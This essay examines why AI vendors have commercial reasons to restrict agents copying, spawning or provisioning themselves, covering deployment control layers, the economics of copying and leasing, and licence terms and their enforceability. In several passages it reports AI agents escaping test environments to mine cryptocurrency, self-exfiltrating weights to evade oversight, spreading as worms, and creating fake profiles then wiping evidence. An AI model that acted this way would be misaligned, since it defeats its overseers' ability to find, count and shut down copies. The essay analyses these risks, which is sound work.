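# Commercial incentives to restrict AI self-copying and autonomy

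## What it means for an AI agent to copy, spawn or provision itself

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It might search files, write code, run the code, read the error and try again. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025 and a software-engineering agent, Codex, that May (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). Many companies now sell such agents and earn money from their use.

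An agent that ran on a machine outside its seller's control, without anyone paying for it, could reduce the seller's income. The seller may therefore have a reason to prevent this that is unrelated to safety. Safety researchers want to prevent some of the same things for other reasons. How much these reasons overlap depends on what the agent does, and "copying itself" can mean several different acts.

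### Who controls a rented coding agent

A twelve-person firm that sells booking software to hotels might rent a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent runs on a model, which consists of weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. This is called inference, and it means feeding in text and computing the text that follows. The booking firm doesn't have the weights. It has access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The firm sends text to the model developer's servers and receives text back, using a secret key that identifies the account to bill.

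A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or agent framework, uses that text to carry out tasks. When an engineer at a firm types a request to fix a double-booking bug, the harness adds standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, then sends it all to the model developer's servers. The reply contains a request to run a command, such as one that opens a file. The harness runs the command on a machine that the firm rents from a cloud company, adds the result to the earlier material and sends it all back. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the job is done, and the model itself is never on the firm's machine. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for the coordinating wrapper and treats the language model as an outside supplier, but most people use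 the word for the two together.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) divides control in much the same way. The cloud provider hosts the environment, the model provider controls the model, toolmakers run their own interfaces, and the application owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. For the booking firm, the division looks like this.

| Part | Who controls it | What that party can do about an unwanted copy |
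|---|---|---|
| Weights, and the servers that run them | Model developer | Keep the file secret; refuse requests from a given key |
| Harness | Harness maker | Limit how many agents the software starts, and where it runs |
| Machine the agent works on | Cloud host | Stop the machine; close the account |
| Keys, permissions and budget | Deployer (the booking firm) | Withdraw keys; withhold approval |

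In practice, model developers often make the harness as well, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that in simple systems a single party may use, host and integrate a program. The European Union's AI Act works with three roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as model providers, system providers and deployers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds the people who run plugin registries, and warns that careful training may not secure a deployment that gives the model broad permissions. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single entity controls the whole chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that a record naming the customer as owner of the system does not by itself make the customer responsible for layers it cannot control.

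The company with the strongest reason to stop a copy may not be the one that can stop it. The cloud host can switch off a machine in a minute, but it earns rent from that machine whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

### Copying, spawning, provisioning and autonomy

Self-copying happens when an agent places its weights, or its harness and memory, on another machine and runs them there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the agent must deploy a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. The looser definition is useful because a rented agent can normally reach only its harness and memory. The booking firm's agent cannot copy its weights, because they were never on its machine. But it could copy the scripts and notes in its folder to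 a second server, where they would run just as well with a working API key.

Self-exfiltration is a form of self-copying in which an agent copies its own weights out of its developer's control without permission. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling agents apart, describes it as a way for a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) to evade oversight.

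An agent spawns when it starts other agents through a service the vendor still hosts. Spawning is an ordinary product feature. Arbel and his co-authors cite the maker of Kimi K2.5, which advertises that the model can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents.

Self-provisioning means that an agent obtains accounts, money, credentials or computing power for its own work. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked with Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Provisioning and copying are separate skills. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the models of the time were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access.

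An agent is more autonomous the longer and more widely it acts without anyone's approval. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. How widely an agent can act depends on which files, accounts and money the deployer lets it use. Users can review each step, but Arbel and colleagues write that in practice most software engineers let the system finish and intervene only if they dislike the result. High autonomy makes unapproved copying easier to miss, but an agent may work for a day without approval and copy nothing. Copying can also happen without autonomy, as when an engineer deploys a model by running a script that installs it on ten servers.

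### Cases that test the definitions

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined household in 2030, where Claude, Anthropic's model, starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. If Anthropic hosts all eighteen, this is spawning rather than self-copying, because no weights move and the company can charge for every request. The household also has a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents at work. If Claude had installed those on a spare computer, that would be neither spawning, because Anthropic does not host them, nor self-copying, because Qwen is a different model. It would be self-provisioning if Claude had first acquired the computer for the purpose. Otherwise it would be one program installing another, which none of the definitions covers.

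A memory file is harder to classify. If the booking firm changes vendors and an employee moves the agent's saved notes to the new one, the agent has not copied itself, though the old vendor may dislike losing a customer for ordinary commercial reasons. If the agent itself sends its notes and harness to another server and connects them to another company's model, it has copied itself in the looser sense but not under the strict definition. Its unfinished plans and contacts carry over, and someone else gets the bill. Whether there is a file to move depends on who keeps it. *HGC* (2026), a proposed scheme for switching agent providers, leaves policy, permissions and the official record with the customer, while the provider's software may keep its own memory.

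In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the vendor's model, copying its ability but not its weights. The vendor's agent only answers questions, so this is neither self-copying nor spawning. But a distilled rival may hurt the vendor's revenue more than any number of stray copies would.

The last case concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though the licence may carry conditions. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes an "AI worm", a program that spreads from computer to computer with a model inside it. Such a worm could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site at each new machine. Both routes count as self-copying because the agent has caused its own model to run somewhere new. Neither is self-exfiltration if the developer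 had already published the weights. The developer also quite possibly loses no sales, however much damage the worm does.

### Why uncontrolled copies worry safety researchers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes between two fears. People may release self-copying agents on purpose, as criminals release worms today, or an agent may copy itself on its own initiative. In either case, the copies are hard to find, count and shut down. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both listed autonomous replication as a capability to track.

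AI agents are difficult to find because they have no body and, so far, no identity documents. Hadfield and Koh note that people are registered at birth and companies are listed in a registry, but AI agents have no equivalent. A log entry may include the name of a well-known model without showing who was running it. Starting a new instance under a false description is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

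It is unclear whether Claude and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. If all instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation stops very little, because the others carry on. But ending an instance that has its own task and memory may stop everything that matters about it. Hadfield and Koh also describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some machines multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can reliably tell them from the well-behaved ones. In every stable outcome of the model, the fast multipliers take over and human consumption falls to zero. This happens because the machines can't be told apart, and the model is an extreme theoretical case rather than a forecast.

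The developer can easily shut down the booking firm's agent by cancelling the key, which stalls every loop that depends on it at its next request. There is no such switch for weights that run on other people's machines. Zhou and Freeman make this point about small models that might spread through smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Euronews (2026), reporting on self-copying experiments by Palisade Research, makes it about hacked computers, where closing one is not enough if working copies already run elsewhere. Nobody yet has a way to verify that every copy of a model is gone. A model's size offers little protection. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

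The urgency of the risk is disputed. Barnett allows that some self-copying systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but in October 2026 still called full escape hypothetical. Anthropic advised hardening systems against such replicators and also preparing for a world where "they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

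### The argument from profit

If the profit motive did keep copies under control, it would be a cheap safeguard, since companies need no persuading to follow it. The case for it has four premises:

1. Unpaid copies of an agent cost its vendor money.
2. The vendor can therefore gain by preventing them.
3. The vendor has the means to prevent them.
4. What prevents unpaid copies also prevents dangerous ones.

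The fourth premise looks weakest at first, because "unpaid" and "dangerous" are different properties. A student who does homework with a pirated model may cost the vendor a sale but endangers nobody, while a fraudster with a valid credit card pays for every request. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Agents could do all of this on a paid copy. The same article quotes a critic of "going rogue" language, who says that the agents in another Anthropic case were only following human instructions. Even if so, the point about payment holds. The premise therefore has to be tested separately for each measure. Keeping the weights secret stops both pirates and escaping agents, whereas charging per request stops only those who cannot or will not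 pay.

The third premise is true of only some vendors. A developer that keeps its weights secret and runs every request on its own servers has a lot of control. A software firm that builds a harness on someone else's model can restrict its own product and little else. A developer that has published its weights cannot take them back.

Vendors have commercial reasons both to restrict copies of a model and to allow them. A Lawfare article on copyright explains that if anyone may copy a book freely, its price falls to the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero for a digital file. Model weights are also a digital file, so this seems to give vendors a reason to restrict copying. But running a model requires costly hardware, even if the weights were free, and some of the people who run unpaid copies would never have bought the original. Preventing copies also takes engineering work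 and can drive customers to vendors with looser rules. When the copy is a spawned sub-agent, somebody pays for it, so the vendor has a reason to want more of them.

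## Why a seller wants to control copies

A novel, a film and a trained AI model all cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. If anyone can copy them freely, the price falls to the cost of one more copy, and the maker cannot recover the cost of the original. *Copying and Copyright* (Varian, 2005) describes this happening in the United States in the 1840s, when the law did not protect foreign authors. American printers raced to reprint whatever had sold well in England. *A Christmas Carol* cost six cents in the United States and $2.50 in England, probably in part because the American edition was a pamphlet or newspaper and the English one was a bound book.

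Some English authors nevertheless earned more from America than from England, because printers would pay for an advance copy that gave them the market to themselves for a few days. AI developers also depend on a head start. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) predicts that within a few months of a leading model's release there will be a better closed model, and a free open-weight model about as good as the original. Even perfect control over copies would therefore protect a developer's income for months rather than decades. The developer has to recover its research, training and running costs in that time, and current models probably lose money once all three are counted.

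Each copy of an agent does work, so a customer with ten jobs to do may want ten copies, whereas a second copy of a novel is of little use to its owner. Someone also has to pay for the hardware and electricity each copy uses for every hour it runs. The agent may even be able to copy itself.

### Charging for an original that will be copied

Copying does not always hurt the seller. In 1979 the Canadian government asked the economist Stan Liebowitz to study how photocopying affected publishers. His study introduced the idea now known as indirect appropriability. Buyers will pay more for an original they can copy, so the seller can collect some of the value of the copies through the price of the original. Varian gives the example of people who would each pay $20 for a CD to play at home and $9 more for a copy to play in the car. The seller can charge $29 for the CD if it allows each buyer to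 make one copy, but only $20 if it forbids copying.

Liebowitz (1985), in *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, looked for this effect in academic journals, which readers photocopied mostly in libraries. Publishers began to charge libraries more than individual subscribers soon after library photocopiers became popular, and the most heavily copied journals had the widest price gaps.

The same reasoning applies to agents, with running costs added. Suppose a customer could use ten agents and values the work of each at $100. If the vendor hosts all ten, it charges $100 for each, pays $40 to run each and earns $600. If the customer may instead license one agent and copy it nine times onto its own machines, each copy costs the customer $50 to run. The ten agents still do $1,000 worth of work, but the customer spends $450 running the copies, so it will pay up to $550 for the licensed agent. The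 vendor runs that agent for $40 and earns $510.

The vendor now sells one agent instead of ten and has lost only $90. All of that comes from running nine agents at $50 instead of $40. In general, if a customer wants *n* agents worth *v* each, the vendor's running cost is *c* and the customer's is *d*, then:

- without copying, the vendor earns *n*(*v* − *c*);
- with copying, it earns *nv* − (*n* − 1)*d* − *c*;
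- copying therefore costs it (*n* − 1)(*d* − *c*).

The value of the work drops out of the last line. What matters is who can run the extra agents more cheaply.

| Customer's cost to run each copy | Most the vendor can charge for the original | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $730 | $690 |
| $40 | $640 | $600 |
| $50 | $550 | $510 |
| $70 | $370 | $330 |

At $40 the vendor is as well off as before, and at $30 it gains by letting the customer copy. Varian finds the same thing with reference books that are expensive to print, where a publisher may earn more by selling a few to libraries at a high price than many to individual readers. With agents, either the vendor or the customer could have the lower cost of running a copy. A large vendor can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a small firm's server may sit idle all night. But a firm that already owns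 the idle server may count only the electricity as the cost of running another copy.

The vendor in this example knows what the work is worth and charges its full value, which a vendor with competitors cannot do. The example still isolates the effect of copying, because the customer, the work and the vendor's bargaining power stay the same.

### Copies that reach other customers

With ten such customers, the vendor earns $6,000 if it hosts every agent, and $5,100 if each customer licenses one agent and copies it in-house at $50. If the first customer instead gives its agent to the other nine for free, the vendor sells only one licence and earns $510.

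The vendor loses this money because the other nine customers pay nothing for their copies. Each gets $1,000 worth of work and spends $500 running its ten agents, so each gains $500. If the first customer could collect those gains, it would pay the vendor up to $5,050 for the original, and the vendor would earn $5,010. In *Economists’ Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy*, Liebowitz (2005) says indirect appropriability is impossible unless the value of a copy gets back, at least in part, to the person who bought the original. Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Private Copying, Appropriability, and Optimal Copying Royalties*, also find that the effects of copying depend largely on whether demand for originals reflects the value of the copies. A library has some idea of what its readers want and can consider that when it buys, but a person who downloads a song from a stranger's hard drive pays the stranger nothing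 and doesn't know who the stranger is.

The economists Boldrin and Levine have argued that creators could manage without copyright because the first buyers would pay a high price for the chance to sell copies. Liebowitz objects that hardly anyone who copies files sells them, and that commercial pirates, who do sell copies, pay nothing to companies like Microsoft or Pixar. Rapid copying would also drive down the price. Klein, Lerner and Murphy calculate that if each original yields 10,000 copies in a period, the price falls by 99.99 percent in that period.

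An AI vendor, unlike a record company, can compete with free copies by running them more cheaply than its customers can. The nine customers with free copies still pay $50 to run each agent, while the vendor can run one for $40. If the vendor offers hosting at just under $50, running a free copy no longer saves anything. Varian calls this limit pricing, which means setting the price low enough that copying is not worth the trouble. The vendor then earns about $10 on each of the 99 agents beyond the licensed one, and ends up with roughly $1,500 instead of $6,000. Even that assumes that somebody still pays $550 to be first, although each customer would rather wait for another's copy.

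### Copies that the seller cannot predict

A vendor that allows copying has to guess how many copies each customer will make, because the right price for the original depends on that number. Suppose only one of the ten customers has work for ten agents and the other nine have work for one each. If the vendor hosts everything and charges $100 for each agent, it earns $1,140. If it allows copying and can tell the customers apart, it charges the big one $550 and the small ones $100 each, and earns $1,050. If it cannot tell them apart, it must pick one price. At $550 only the big customer buys, and the vendor earns $510. At $100 everyone buys one licence, the big customer makes nine free copies, and the vendor earns $600. Even at the better price, the vendor earns $540 less than it would by hosting, a loss of almost half its profit, and $450 of that comes from not knowing who would copy.

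Journal publishers got around this problem because libraries are easy to recognise. An AI vendor can charge large customers more than small ones, but a customer's size is a poor guide to how many agents it will run. Once agents can copy themselves, that number may also change within an afternoon, and even the customer may not know what it is.

Patented seed is the closest thing to a legal precedent. Monsanto sold soybean seed that could survive its weedkiller, under a licence to plant it for one season only. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary beans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed the field and kept seed from the plants that survived, harvesting eight crops this way. In 2013 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $84,456 against him (the opinion is reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property). The Court reasoned that if a buyer could make and sell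 endless copies, the patent would protect the invention for only one sale.

Bowman had also argued that because beans sprout naturally, the planted bean, rather than he, had made the copies. The justices called this a "blame-the-bean defense" and pointed out that he had planted, tended and harvested every crop. But they left open what would happen if a product copied itself outside the purchaser's control. An AI agent that copied itself without being asked would raise that question directly. A vendor unsure whether it could charge its customer for such copies would have more reason to make them technically impossible.

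Buyers might solve the problem themselves by refusing to pay for agents that spend their time making more agents. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), the source of the model of multiplying machines that Hadfield and Koh summarise, examines this possibility. In the model, when buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, machines that multiply too fast sell at a discount, firms use fewer of them, and they die out.

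When buyers can judge a machine only by imperfect signs of its performance, the discount on machines that multiply too fast fails to stop them from spreading. A machine that multiplies slightly too fast looks almost the same as a good one, so its price hardly falls, but it still leaves more descendants. Ely and Szentes prove that as the deviation gets smaller, the price penalty becomes negligible relative to the reproductive advantage. The firms in their model are small, take prices as given, and don't own the design. A vendor that loses a sale whenever someone runs an unpaid copy has a reason to stop machines from multiplying, which those firms lack.

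### Renting instead of selling

The simplest way to prevent all this is to keep the weights and sell only their use. Sellers had reasons to rent out products rather than sell them long before copying became easy. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells a durable product ends up competing with its own future sales. *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) explains the argument clearly.

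Suppose an agent stays useful for two years and has no running costs. Ten keen customers value a year's use at $500, and ten others value it at $200. A vendor that rents out the agent charges $500 a year, serves only the keen customers and takes in $10,000 over the two years. A vendor that sells it would like to charge them $1,000. But once they have bought, only the other customers are left, and the vendor will cut its price to $200 to sell them the second year's use. The keen customers expect this. By waiting, each could get a year's use worth $500 for $200, a gain of $300, so none will pay more than $700 at the start. The vendor takes in $7,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, $1,000 less than it would have earned by renting.

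The vendor in this example can cut its price only once, whereas Coase's monopolist can cut it at any time. Buyers expect that monopolist to lower its price, so they won't pay more than the low price even on the first day. Renting removes the temptation to cut the price, because the keen customers come back every year and a cut would reduce what the seller earns from each of them.

Coase's argument is probably weaker for AI models than for machinery, because it concerns a monopolist and AI developers have rivals. Wiley and colleagues also report later work in which a monopolist can keep its price up because the goods wear out and buyers return for replacements. An AI model doesn't wear out, but customers still return if a better one appears every few months. *Sale or Lease?* finds that selling can be more profitable than renting when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because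 a firm that rents has to keep its charge low to reach the mass market.

Renting can also suit both sides. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation held more than 75 percent of its market and refused to sell its most important machines, and in 1953 an American judge ruled that its leases kept competitors out. Wiley and colleagues think the judge was wrong and that most of the company's leasing was efficient. When the US government made IBM offer its computers for sale in 1956, most customers kept renting. An AI developer's customers have similar reasons to rent, since renting lets them avoid buying expensive chips and move to the next model when it appears.

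A developer might host its model only for convenience and still end up with strong control over copies, whether it charges a flat fee or by the token.

### When unpaid copies help the seller

Software firms sometimes leave their programs easy to copy. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, offer a reason this can be profitable. People want a program that others already use, because it saves them effort in learning and customising it. Economists call this a network effect. Pirates add to the number of users, which can make the program more attractive to paying customers. A firm that does nothing about piracy can therefore earn more and even charge less. According to *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, this requires a strong network effect, and protection must drive most pirates away instead of turning them into buyers.

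Suppose a vendor makes a profit of $600 from each of its 100 paying customers, while 50 other firms run unpaid copies on their own machines. If five of those firms would otherwise have bought the product, tolerating the copies costs the vendor $3,000. It breaks even if the 50 extra users make the product worth $30 more to each paying customer and the vendor can raise its price by that much. If 40 of the firms would have bought it, the break-even price increase is $240.

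Agents could well have network effects. Engineers share instructions and connectors for the harness they know, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of one type may work better with others of the same type. But Liebowitz wrote in 2005 that nobody had documented a market in which the network effect of copying outweighed the lost sales, though he conceded that this was more plausible for software than for music. He also noted that a firm that benefits from free samples can hand them out itself. *On Software Piracy* concludes that a developer should always protect its program against retail pirates, who sell copies, however strong the network effect.

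Running costs further limit when the vendor can afford to tolerate unpaid copies. If it hosted ten agents for each of those fifty firms for free, it would spend $20,000, or $200 per paying customer. Unpaid use costs the vendor little mainly when the copier supplies the hardware, but then the vendor cannot switch the copies off.

### What to forbid, tolerate and sell

A vendor that cares only about profit should be as willing to sell extra agents on its own servers as it is to sell the first, as long as each brings in more than it costs to run. It can also sell a customer the right to make copies in-house if the customer can run them about as cheaply as the vendor would, the number of copies is predictable, and the copies stay in-house. A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines might be such a customer.

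The vendor should forbid customers to sell copies or give them away, and it should forbid copying when neither side can predict how many copies will be made. This ban covers an agent that copies itself unasked if the copies can run without the vendor. Enforcement is worth no more than the losses it could prevent. In the ten-customer example, the vendor should spend at most $90 per customer to stop in-house copying, but up to $4,500 to stop the agent from spreading among customers, even after the vendor has cut its hosting price.

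Copies are worth tolerating when the people who make them would never have paid, use their own hardware, and make the product more useful to paying customers. Students and hobbyists are the usual examples. A seller also has little commercial reason to act against a worm that doesn't reduce its sales.

A copy of the harness alone still calls the developer's model, so the developer earns money from it as long as someone pays for the usage. A firm that sells only the harness, however, may want to prevent such copies.

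## Licences and terms of use

Once a vendor has decided which copies to forbid, it can start by writing the ban into a contract. Customers of a hosted model, such as the booking firm, accept terms of use when they open an account, and people who download an open-weight model receive a licence with the file. These documents are easy to write and cover every customer at once, but they only restrain people who have accepted them and who either keep their word or fear the consequences of breaking it.

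### What three developers forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms took effect in June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. They prohibit customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models, and from reselling access without approval. Anthropic's 2026 terms for schools include the same restrictions and also prohibit customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the service. The company's usage policy of September 2025 bans using automation to create accounts.

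Anthropic's consumer terms, as of June 2026, forbid individual subscribers to share their logins or API keys. An earlier version barred automated access unless the user had an API key or explicit permission. Without such permission, an agent could not run on a flat-fee chat subscription and needed an API key, which Anthropic bills per request. In February 2026 Anthropic clarified how its terms applied to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026), the company restricted subscribers from connecting such programs to their subscriptions and urged them to switch to API keys.

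OpenAI and Google have similar rules. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes OpenAI terms from 2023 that forbid customers from developing competing models with the output and from extracting data by automated means outside the API. OpenAI's December 2024 terms keep the ban on developing competing models and also forbid users from sharing credentials or getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send. A February 2025 version of Google's Gemini API terms also bans developing competing models, as well as extracting or replicating the model's weights.

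The bans on competition differ in scope. Suppose the booking firm asks its rented agent to write a new harness that works with any company's model. The harness might count as a competing product under Anthropic's wording, but it would not breach the OpenAI and Google clauses, which cover only competing models.

### Which clauses protect revenue and which protect the public

One way to sort these clauses is to ask whether enough money would settle the vendor's objection.

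| What the clause forbids | Would money settle it? | Effect on a dangerous copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a competing model | Probably, at a high price | None, unless the rival model is itself dangerous |
| Resale without approval | Yes, since the vendor can sell its approval | Little; an agent may have an account of its own |
| Sharing logins or keys | Partly | Helps the vendor see which customer runs an agent |
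| Creating accounts automatically | Partly | Hinders an agent that collects accounts |
| Extracting the weights | Rarely | Keeps the model where the developer can switch it off |
| Breaking into other systems | No | Covers an agent that hacks a machine to copy itself |

The last row comes from the earlier version of Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbade people to use the service to gain unauthorised access to any system or to deceive anyone. That clause covers much of what safety researchers fear from self-provisioning agents. The clauses in the middle of the table serve both commercial and safety purposes. For example, a shared key costs the vendor a subscription and hides who is responsible for what an agent does.

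None of these clauses stops the booking firm's agent from working unsupervised for a month, starting fifty sub-agents, or moving its scripts to a second server the firm rents, as long as it uses the firm's key and stays within the rate limits. A profit-seeking vendor would leave these gaps because it gets paid for every request.

Developers also enforce their rules unevenly. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice that the same companies' policies restricted. OpenAI did protect voters by banning a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. It also threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which at least partly protected a trade secret. Henderson and Lemley expect market incentives to push companies to enforce their terms against competitors long before they enforce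 their terms against harmful use.

### What open-weight licences ask for

Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the weights. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Users are counted only at release, so the condition applies to a handful of very large companies and not to firms that pass the threshold later. Anyone who redistributes the model must display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to make another model must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. An attached policy forbids uses such as writing malware.

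The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence. The one added condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to show the name "Kimi K2" on screen. The licence does not list any forbidden uses.

The size thresholds and naming rules protect revenue or reputation, and only Meta's acceptable use policy is meant to protect the public. Neither threshold counts agents, so a firm with fifty customers could run a million copies of either model without owing anything. An agent that installed Llama 4 on ten servers at its deployer's request would not break any rule, but an AI worm that carried the weights from one hacked computer to the next would break the malware ban.

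Some developers have also used open-weight licences to try to prevent distillation. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who distribute a model improved this way to start its name with "Llama". Stability AI, which makes image generators, still had a similar ban in its July 2024 licence.

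### Why the terms may be hard to enforce

Software companies usually enforce their licences through copyright. A customer needs permission to copy the program, and loses that permission by breaking the licence's conditions. This works only if somebody owns a copyright. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that anybody owns one in model weights.

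American copyright law requires a human author and does not cover procedures or methods of operation. Engineers choose a model's training data and method, but an automated process sets its weights, which are billions of individual numbers. The weights also work as a procedure for turning an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights probably fail both tests. A model's output text also has no human author unless the user contributed enough to count as one, and most developers assign whatever rights they have in it to the user.

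Courts protect compiled computer programs, which are also files of unreadable numbers, so a developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result. A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but taking everything one can scrape from the internet involves little creative selection. A developer that told a court its model contains the training data would also help the writers and newspapers suing AI companies for copying their work. The software that runs the weights probably qualifies for copyright, but a competitor can write its own.

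Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. Most American courts will enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking, but people often upload open-weight models again with the licence changed or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy has clicked on nothing. The terms may also conflict with federal law, which overrides state contract law when a contract recreates a right that copyright law withholds. Courts disagree about when this happens:

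- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a database that copyright did not cover, because a contract binds only the two parties to it.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a website that transcribed song lyrics. Google had displayed the transcriptions, but the website didn't own the lyrics and was trying to control copying by contract.
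- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California refused to let the social media company X use its terms to stop a firm from collecting and selling public posts. The judge said X was building a private copyright system of its own.

Henderson and Lemley regard the lyrics case as almost the same as distillation. They expect bans on competing models to do worst in court, because these bans both imitate copyright and restrict competition. Terms against harmful use should do better because they concern what people do with a model rather than whether they copy it. On this reasoning, a clause forbidding self-copying would be hard to classify, because its purpose might be public safety but the act it forbids is copying.

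Other laws help developers less than one might expect. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, a person with lawful access to a website does not commit computer fraud merely by breaking its rules. Trade secret law explicitly allows reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model terms. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting early Llama weights but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

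*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, starts from the same gap in copyright but raises a different concern, that the contracts protect vendors too well. A vendor that sells a service never hands over the weights. Its contract gives the customer rights only to the model's output, reserves every other right, and forbids the customer to rebuild the model from that output. The vendor gets nearly all the benefits of ownership without claiming to own anything. The essay asks courts to examine such terms more closely, though not to strike them all down. It also treats a 2025 ruling that let Anthropic train on copyrighted books as confirming that copyright does not cover weights. That reads too much into the ruling, which concerned what a developer may copy to train a model, not whether anyone may copy the model afterwards.

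The two arguments are compatible if we consider hosted and downloaded models separately. OpenAI or Anthropic can close an account without going to court, so weak legal rights matter less to them. Meta can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. A court could improve Meta's position by recognising copyright in weights, and any developer would have a stronger case with a negotiated contract than with terms posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures forbid harmful conduct directly, since a statute also binds people who never agreed to a contract. They are sceptical of laws that work through licences. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, obliges developers to require by contract that licensees keep the hidden labels on AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them.

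### Who is bound when an agent makes the copy

An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract because the law does not treat it as a person, so developers make the customer responsible for what the agent does. Under the terms in Anthropic's contract with a US reseller, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and the consumer terms make individuals responsible in the same way. If the booking firm's agent shares the firm's key with a stranger's program, the firm has broken the agreement, even if nobody at the firm knew.

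An agent may also accept new terms on the firm's behalf, for instance by ticking a box to open an account with a cloud company. American law has allowed for this since about 2000. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A federal statute adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. This is easy to show if the firm told its agent to rent a server, but much harder if the agent rented one against instructions.

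Contractual responsibility ends at the first person who has not agreed to the terms. Suppose the agent sends its harness and notes to someone else's machine, and the copy runs there on an open-weight model that came without a licence. The machine's owner has no agreement with the vendor. The vendor may have a claim against the twelve-person booking firm, but the firm may not be able to pay for the damage, and suing it does not stop the copy. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about distillation, where a rival that trains on outputs someone else posted online has no contract with the developer.

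### Copies that nobody can trace

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, law professor Fagan (2026) asks who owns an AI system that another AI system created without instructions. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that nobody does, and warned that people would then disown their AI systems to avoid tax on what the systems earn. Fagan thinks old property rules can be used to assign an owner.

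The article imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds a program to search patents for gaps between existing inventions and tells it to make a profit. The program sets up its own business, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on gaps it never reported. Fagan would give the business to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, such as a cow's calf, a field's crop or the interest on savings. Fagan defends this on economic grounds, arguing that a company will invest less in building useful AI systems if it can lose what they produce.

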